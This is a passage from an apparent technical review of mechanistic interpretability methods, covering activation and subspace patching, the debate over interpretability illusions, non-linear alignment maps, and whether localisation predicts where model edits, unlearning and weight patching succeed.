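The tests covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three measures below give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better. Specificity is the damage to the task under study minus the average damage to other tasks.

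| Method | Damage from removing the circuit | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The first row has an advantage because the experimenters picked the highest-scoring settings. With one setting per model, the average gain over plain noising is at most 0.01. Interactions that badly distort the scores of individual heads may therefore do much less harm to the average quality of the circuits built from those scores. The practical benefit in Llama-3.1-8B is speed, since training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising.

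Training on shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads in all three models. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. One likely reason is that the tests let the remaining heads respond as usual when the circuit is removed. A ranking that ignores their response restores the expected order of the name movers and backups, but it predicts the effect of an ordinary ablation less well.

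### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right, as some epidemiologists do when two causes of a disease depend on each other. When the interaction is large, a component's score may not hold in another context, and a ranking may miss mechanisms involving several components. They don't recommend trying to eliminate it. Ranking by denoising avoids it and closer prompts shrink it, but both lose the induction heads, and only a full search over combinations would be sure to control for it.

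Following this advice takes no extra runs if an experimenter has already done both noising and denoising on the same prompts, since those runs give all four outputs. Mean ablation and optimal ablation don't allow the calculation. They have no matching corrupted run, because no corrupted prompt produces the replacement activation.

Interpreting the result is harder. The main case study uses the IOI circuit, whose heads were already grouped by function. Wang and colleagues had identified those functions partly by removing heads in combination, the kind of search that interaction terms are supposed to help avoid. Without those labels, nobody could tell from a negative term whether a head was a name mover, a backup or something else, and even with them, the terms were misleading about three backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also warn that when a function is spread over many components, each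 term mixes several contributions and is hard to interpret.

There is some evidence that interactions follow regular patterns in larger models. Ahmad and colleagues describe the interaction terms as growing linearly with the size of the patch on the IOI task, and they relate this to the roughly proportional responses they measured in larger models. But where a model's judgement depended largely on two core neurons, small changes to both at once shifted the later responses by more than the sum of the separate shifts, so the effect of changing one neuron depended on the state of the other.

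## Does patching a subspace give a truer answer?

Patching a direction leaves the rest of a component's activation unchanged, which should make the result more specific. But it also combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the combination may never occur on a real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

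### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching a direction, like patching a whole component, changes the output only if the two prompts' activations differ along that direction and moving along it affects the output. However, a learned direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

Let $d$ and $m$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The direction $d$ tracks the variable but has no effect on the output, because later weights don't use it. The direction $m$ would affect the output, but activations have the same value along it on all normal inputs. Patching along $d$ therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does patching along $m$, since the two prompts have the same value along $m$.

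Now suppose the two prompts differ by $\Delta$ along $d$, and the experimenter patches along $v = (d + m)/\sqrt{2}$. The prompts differ by $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,d + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,m$$

The first term has no effect, but the second moves the activation by $\Delta/2$ along $m$, a direction in which it never normally varies. The output changes as if the experimenter had changed the variable. An equal mixture of $d$ and $m$ gives the largest movement along $m$, so a method that searches for large effects will tend to find that mixture.

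Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit therefore plays the role of $d$, the second that of $m$, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5. We therefore can't tell from the outputs alone which patch used the network's normal route.

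Directions like $d$ occur in trained models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models that predict closing brackets. A probe, a simple model trained to read out a variable, could recover a measure of distance from these models' activations. Removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions the probe relied on barely changed the models' predictions, while removing the same number of random dimensions did substantial damage.

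### Name positions in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which of the two name positions to avoid. This signal travels through the residual stream past MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction carrying the signal, once among that layer's neurons and once in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used in training.

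They measured the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference between the names on average, and above that it prefers the wrong one. They also split each learned direction into a part that affects later computation through the model's weights and a part that has no effect. For the MLP layer, this split is exact. Its 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect.

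| What the experimenters patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
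| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction behaves like $v$. Patching it removes almost half the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that has no influence of its own is removed. The two parts have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

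When the layer's weights were replaced with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the layer learned.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues also used a gradient to calculate separately the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The split is less exact here because every direction in the stream can affect some later component, so they approximated it using the inputs that determine where the three name movers attend.

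They expect the problem to be common. When two heads communicate through the residual stream, every MLP layer between them receives a copy of the signal, so some combination of its neurons will track the variable. The layer can also write in almost any direction of the stream, including the one the later head reads. DAS could therefore seem to find the variable in each of these layers, even if none of them takes part.

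### Factual recall

Makelov and colleagues repeated the test on facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction to change the model's answer when patched, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". These patches often succeeded in the MLP layers, but the effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of each direction that passes through the later weights. Patching all of a layer's neurons had a negligible effect on the choice between the two answers.

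A related experiment changed facts by removing an activation's component along a single direction, without a source prompt. The score was 1 if the model became certain of the new answer and 0 if the new answer's probability didn't change. When the ignored part of the direction was excluded, every score was below 0.001.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that activations vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, and that nothing in training forces those directions to be perpendicular to the ones that later weights ignore. A good description of a distributed variable will therefore usually include some of these ignored directions. The same is true of ordinary patches to whole neurons, so they see the effect as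 a fact about the geometry of representations that an interpretability method should be able to discover.

They illustrate this with the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the correct answer. The later weights respond only to the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a part that does not, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching with only the first part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

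The result depends on the length of the vector, however. Wu and colleagues used the part that later weights read without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that this part defines, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so the third unit passes. (A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.)

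But the combination of the first two units also passes the rescaled test. The toy network has only one output, so the later weights read only one direction, and both candidates reduce to it. The test therefore can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network. This supports the reply's doubts about the test, though not for the reason given. In GPT-2, the weights read 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

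Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS routinely gives much higher scores, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They object that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing anything important. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the logit difference, but the answer is the same.

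That objection is weaker for the IOI result. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a large change even though the right name would still be more likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on a single pair of facts just has to make the model give the source prompt's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. The IOI experiment was already set up this way, so the criticism doesn't explain its result.

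### What the two sides disagree about

The two groups agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and found that patching the learned direction produced the expected answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues believe this too. Neither group rejects DAS. Geiger, who helped develop it, is listed as an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

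The two groups disagree about what a successful patch should establish. Makelov and colleagues want to explain the route the model uses on normal inputs, so they consider a patch misleading if it works by opening another route. Wu and colleagues also want to know what the network can do under intervention. They write that well-supported examples of the effect would be evidence of "latent causal structure".

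The two sides also differ over which parts of a network count as natural units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network could be described with rotated axes, so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal and the other two axes play the roles of $d$ and $m$. They consider this less reasonable in GPT-2, because it would mean mixing the activations of MLP neurons with those of the residual stream. Their argument therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful, which they defend by citing evidence that heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work.

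Another description of the same arithmetic is that the layer contains two directions, $d + m$ and $d - m$, that both carry the variable and have opposite effects on the output. Patching the whole layer changes both, so the effects cancel, while patching one of them reveals its effect. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but find it unlikely, because such pairs would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers. Their random-weight experiment supports their view. Under either description, the MLP result is misleading about where GPT-2 computes the position of a name.

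### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to examine such results without choosing between these descriptions. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the IOI table, patching the rest of the MLP activation would move the output back by about 55 percentage points. Patching the rest of the residual stream would move it back by about 17, so even the direction that passed every test has a somewhat inflated effect.

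Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this inflation to training objectives that keep rewarding larger effects. In one test, they patched the final state, from which the model computes its answer. Patching that whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. On film reviews, patching DAS directions in six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the results came close to that target in all fourteen models of the wider experiment.

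The same comparison is useful inside a network, where DAS found effects even at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. The comparison requires no training, and experimenters often already run it as a baseline. But even if patching a direction has the same effect as patching the whole state, the direction may not be the right one, since a mixture of useful and useless directions could produce the same total effect.

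### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching between ordinary prompts can push a model into states that never occur in training, just as adding Gaussian noise can. Movement along $m$ is one example. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens and when it matters. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

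Suppose the natural activations for one class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, including points at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce points outside the natural region unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

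To measure the problem in real models, they used the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of activations into another if we picture each set as a pile of earth. They compared patched activations with natural ones, and compared natural activations with each other as a baseline. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. With all three, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than the baseline distance, though this doesn't mean the methods' results were wrong.

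Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the experimenter is making a claim about. In the earlier example, the half of the patch along $d$ is harmless. A shift can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs) or changes behaviour only in some other context.

They give an example of each with a small invented network. In the first, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a B input makes the network answer A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs, that answer depends entirely on a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input. In the second, the same patch looks successful until a context signal rises above 0.75, when the network switches to a third class, C. On natural activations, the network never answers C because of this signal when the signal is below 1. An experimenter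 who tested only one context would miss the change.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway may not matter if the goal is only to control the output, but it matters a great deal when explaining how the model normally produces that output.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. The experimenter averages natural activations that already have the values the patched activation is supposed to have. The penalty grows with both the distance and the angle between the patched activation and this average. For example, if a patch should produce "first pair matches, second pair doesn't", the target is the average activation over real inputs with that combination.

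In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made patched activations more natural without lowering DAS's accuracy. In a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes, training the directions with a version of the penalty alone, rather than on behaviour alone, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of their training. Across the runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

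This is promising, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from artificial data. The penalty discourages harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. They caution that smaller shifts make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Arad and colleagues' warning about flexible non-linear versions of DAS has a theoretical basis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map between activations and variables, success tells us nothing about the network. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

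- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input leaves a unique activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from it. If every output is reachable, some activation will always make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore compute that answer itself and select an activation that produces it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

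Their experiments show that training can get close. They first used the equality task on which Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS. Accuracy again fell substantially in a later layer with a linear map, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear map, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The non-linear map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

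They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times or in reverse order. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also achieved high accuracy on the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

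In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This is a reason to prefer linear maps here, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that preference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task.

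The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from training, apparently because they had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Not every proposed algorithm fit in practice, either. On the equality task, an algorithm that stored the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy. Further tests suggested this was because the map wasn't flexible enough.

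### What a subspace result needs

Before treating a learned subspace as the location of a variable, an experimenter should test it on counterfactuals that differ from the training ones in more than the choice of prompts. For the IOI task, that means new names and sentence templates. The non-linear maps in Pythia failed this test, and directions trained on a single pair of facts probably would too. But passing isn't enough, because the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer still had its effect on new names and a new template.

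That direction failed when Makelov and colleagues tested its parts separately. The experimenter should remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, then check that most of the effect remains and that what is left of the direction varies between natural inputs. Patching the whole component shows whether the rest of the activation normally cancels the effect. These tests are easiest to interpret in the residual stream. At a given token, every earlier component writes to the stream, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there first, although this gives a less specific location than a single layer or head.

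The experimenter also needs to limit the alignment map before seeing the results, usually to a linear map with few dimensions. Even then, the experimenter needs to train the same map on a randomly initialised copy of the model as a control, to measure how much accuracy the map can achieve without anything the model has learned. If accuracy is nearly as high on the random copy, the subspace is not evidence of where the trained model represents the variable.

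## Does localisation predict where a change to the model will work?

If patching finds where a model stores a fact or skill, editing the weights there should work better than editing them elsewhere. This is a separate test of localisation, because a patch affects only a single run, while a weight edit affects every later run. An experimenter could correctly identify what a model uses during a run and still not know which weights to edit.

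### The rank-one edit

Causal tracing had led Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, so they designed ROME, an edit that changes one weight matrix in one of those layers. It adds the product of two vectors, $uv^{\top}$, so the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes by $(v \cdot x)\,u$, where $v$ responds to the subject (the Space Needle, say) and $u$ raises the probability of a new answer ("Paris"). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average score of 99% for this edit at layer 6 of GPT-J, where 100% would mean that the model gave the new answer a probability of 1.

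Hase and colleagues also got average scores above 96% at all the other layers they tried except the last, so success at the traced layers is not evidence that those layers are special.

### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues then tested whether tracing could predict the best layer to edit for each fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP layers in windows of five and recorded how much of the lost probability came back at each layer. They also edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time. If tracing predicts where editing works, the facts with the strongest tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there.

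Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. Nearly every edit succeeded except at the last layer, and the spread of the scores is close to what it would be if the last layer scored about 0 and all the others about 1. The regression mostly reflects how poorly edits work at the last layer, so there was almost no other variation for tracing to explain.

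The paraphrase score is a better test because it can vary more. It measures whether the new answer also appears when the experimenter rewords the prompt. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in this score, but adding the tracing effect explained just 2.4 percentage points more.

The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when the experimenters localised facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This last check matters because if a fact is spread over most of the model, editing any layer would change part of it.

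### Five versions of the editing problem

Adding a new fact may not require changing the old one, so Hase and colleagues also tried edits more similar to causal tracing. They used four methods: ROME, a variant called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table shows how much variance the choice of layer explains, as a range across the four methods, and the largest improvement from adding the tracing effect.

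| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
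| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even though noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The erasure row is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help an experimenter delete it. Causal tracing added very little to predictions of where a change would work, even for fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and goal as tracing.

These experiments cover only short factual prompts, edits to MLP layers, and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Tracing could not predict which layer to edit for a particular fact, but it had drawn attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

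### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

Wang and Veitch started from an existing method that trains a probe on each head and selects the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. The method then adds a vector to each selected head's output, based on the average difference between that head's outputs for true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with random sets of 16 heads, it often had no noticeable effect.

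This is weaker evidence for the selected heads than it appears, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe may have received a poor vector. To make the comparison fair, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question. Editing the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer, but in many cases so did editing 16 random heads.

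They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training every layer, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work, but 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

The single-head edit wrote to the residual stream through one head, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The other 19 heads fell short, so location made some difference, though the probes didn't predict it. The experiment doesn't directly test patching, because the original heads were chosen by probing. It does show that a trained edit needs the same kind of control as a trained subspace, which is a comparison with edits trained equally well at random locations.

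Wang and Veitch distinguish two senses of localisation. In the weak sense, a successful edit always localises a behaviour, because it shows that editing that place can change the behaviour. In the strong sense, the place has to be unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require localisation in the strong sense, which a successful edit doesn't establish.

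### Overriding a mechanism from outside

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing finds where activations carry information about the fact during a run. An edit at another layer can override that information, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream.

Suppose the layers around layer 15 raise the logit of "Seattle" by 6 when the prompt mentions the Space Needle. An edit at layer 5 or layer 20 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 10 will change the answer, even though the layers around 15 still raise the logit of "Seattle". Tracing would correctly identify where the model gets the fact, but edits at other layers would still succeed.

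Hase and colleagues acknowledge that, even with this explanation, it is surprising that an edit works at so many different depths. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) makes the distinction precise for unlearning, which is training a model to lose specific knowledge. It defines the value of a set of weights as the quality of the model after a complete unlearning run in which only those weights can change. That value depends on the training objective, the number of weights and the course of training, while a localisation score describes the model before unlearning begins. Measuring the value directly takes a full training run for every candidate set.

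The best layers to train can also depend on the aim of the edit, even for the same kind of knowledge. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that training only the attention layers tended to preserve more of the model's other knowledge when changing one or ten synthetic facts. Training all layers or only the MLP layers worked better for forgetting an entire relationship. A single map of where the model stores its facts could not have predicted both results.

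*From Latents to Wires* (2026) takes the opposite position, that edits should target the components that produce the unwanted output during a run. This is reasonable for blocking the output but riskier for removing the knowledge, because the model might still retrieve it by another route.

### Edits that resist recovery

If an edit can override a fact without removing it, the original prompt is a poor test of whether the edit was in the right location. A more demanding test is whether anyone can still get the old fact out of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used such tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that some kinds of localisation do help.

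Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which components to train. The first, which they call output tracing, scores components by their effect on the final answer, and includes causal tracing and attribution patching. In the second, they looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact and add it to the residual stream. For a set of athletes and their sports, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose quickly. For more varied facts, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly to the logits, and then the MLP layers that influence the answer through those components.

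The second approach can also be a form of patching, but it is used to find an intermediate step, much as Mueller measured effects on a feature instead of on the final output.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components to replace the old answers with new ones. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same for output tracing, for the lookup layers and for randomly chosen components. When they changed the sports of individual athletes, the methods differed in three ways:

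- On multiple-choice questions, which had a different format from the training prompts, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits chosen by other methods.
- They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
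- After edits chosen by output tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

Edits chosen by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with the earlier negative result. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing random components, random MLP layers or all MLP layers together, so the benefit doesn't come only from training fewer weights or avoiding attention.

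The advantage varied by task. When the experimenters changed the sport of every basketball player (or every baseball or football player) to golf, most methods performed about equally. The retraining test was informative only for edits to individual athletes, because recovery on the other tasks was too easy or too hard for every method. The probe result is less independent than the other two, because probes had helped to choose the lookup layers.

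These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tried to predict the best layer for each fact and mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer. Guo and colleagues instead chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts and measured whether the old answers stayed gone.

The benefit of localisation also seems to depend on how small a part the experimenter edits. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that edits selected neurons, and it performed worse when the neurons were chosen at random. ROME, which edits a whole weight matrix, lost only a little performance without localisation. This may be because a whole matrix can write almost anything to the residual stream, so its location matters less than that of a few neurons.

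A location measured before training may also be out of date afterwards. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes that training moves attention circuits around but leaves MLP circuits mostly in place. Localisation would then help more with removing facts than with removing skills such as copying repeated text. An outdated or mistaken location is hard to recover from because some unlearning methods can change only the weights in the components that localisation selected, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out.

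### Patching weights instead of activations

A component's activation depends on its weights and its input. Let $f(W, x)$ be the output of a head with weights $W$ and input $x$, and suppose an experimenter wants to know how fine-tuning changed a base model. Patching the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model replaces $f(W_{\text{base}}, x_{\text{base}})$ with $f(W_{\text{tuned}}, x_{\text{tuned}})$. The patch can have a large effect even if fine-tuning didn't change this head's weights, because the head's input from earlier layers is different in the tuned model.

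Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights instead in *Weight Patching*, which gives $f(W_{\text{tuned}}, x_{\text{base}})$. If the head's weights are the same in both models, the effect is exactly zero. They apply this to instruction following in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, using instructions such as to avoid commas or write only in capital letters. They score each patch by how far it moves the base model's internal state towards a direction associated with following the instruction.

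For the capital letters instruction, the two methods selected largely different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both experiments. When Sun and colleagues traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supplied them, they found that weight patching had also selected about a third to a half of those neurons. The heads therefore seem to collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons help to create.

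Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons from the tuned model into the base model. Those chosen by weight patching consistently recovered more of the ability to follow instructions than those chosen by activation patching. The comparison favours weight patching, though, because the weight-patching score already measures the effect of copying weights between the same two models.

They also used the scores to merge models trained for different purposes, giving each model more influence over the components that mattered most to it. Merging a coding model with an instruction-following model gave an average benchmark score of 37.8, compared with 34.1 for simple averaging and 34.5 for the best earlier method. Merging with the scores gave the best average in three of the four combinations tested. But they didn't compare it with a merge based on shuffled scores, which would show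 how much of the gain comes from the localisation.

Weight patching also needs two versions of the same model. It can identify the weights that fine-tuning changed in a useful way, but it can't locate something that both versions learned in their original training.

### Predicting damage is easier than choosing an edit

A patching score is most likely to predict a change that resembles the patch, so noising a head should be a fair guide to the effect of removing it. This is why the removal experiments by Pinier and colleagues could succeed even though tracing failed to predict edits. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that ablating localised heads removes targeted capabilities, but distinguishes this from reliable unlearning. Installing a new answer differs from removal because many places in the model can add information that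 the original mechanism never used.

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a practical use for predicting damage. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less because it compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, but this makes it worse at retrieving exact details. The researchers used patching to choose a quarter of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B to keep full attention, and converted the rest to linear attention.

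They noised each head while holding later attention outputs at their clean values, so that later attention layers could not compensate. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that supplied input to the important ones. The table compares the resulting model with one that kept full attention in the same quarter of the heads in every layer. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Fixed quarter of each layer | Heads chosen by patching |
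|---|---|---|
| Single-key retrieval, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| Single-key retrieval, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 62.6 | 81.7 |
| Multi-key retrieval, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Multi-key retrieval, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| Harder reasoning and knowledge tests | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Easier reasoning and knowledge tests | 62.6 | 62.7 |

Choosing heads at random gave nearly the same results as the fixed rule when done within each layer, and worse results when done across the whole model. Letting some layers keep more heads than others therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The patching scores also remained useful even though both models in the table were trained further after the conversion, which changed their weights.

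The large gains are all on retrieval. Tan and colleagues had ranked the heads using the same five kinds of retrieval task, with shorter prompts. The gain on the harder reasoning tests was only 3 points, so the ranking may be less useful for abilities that the patching prompts didn't cover.
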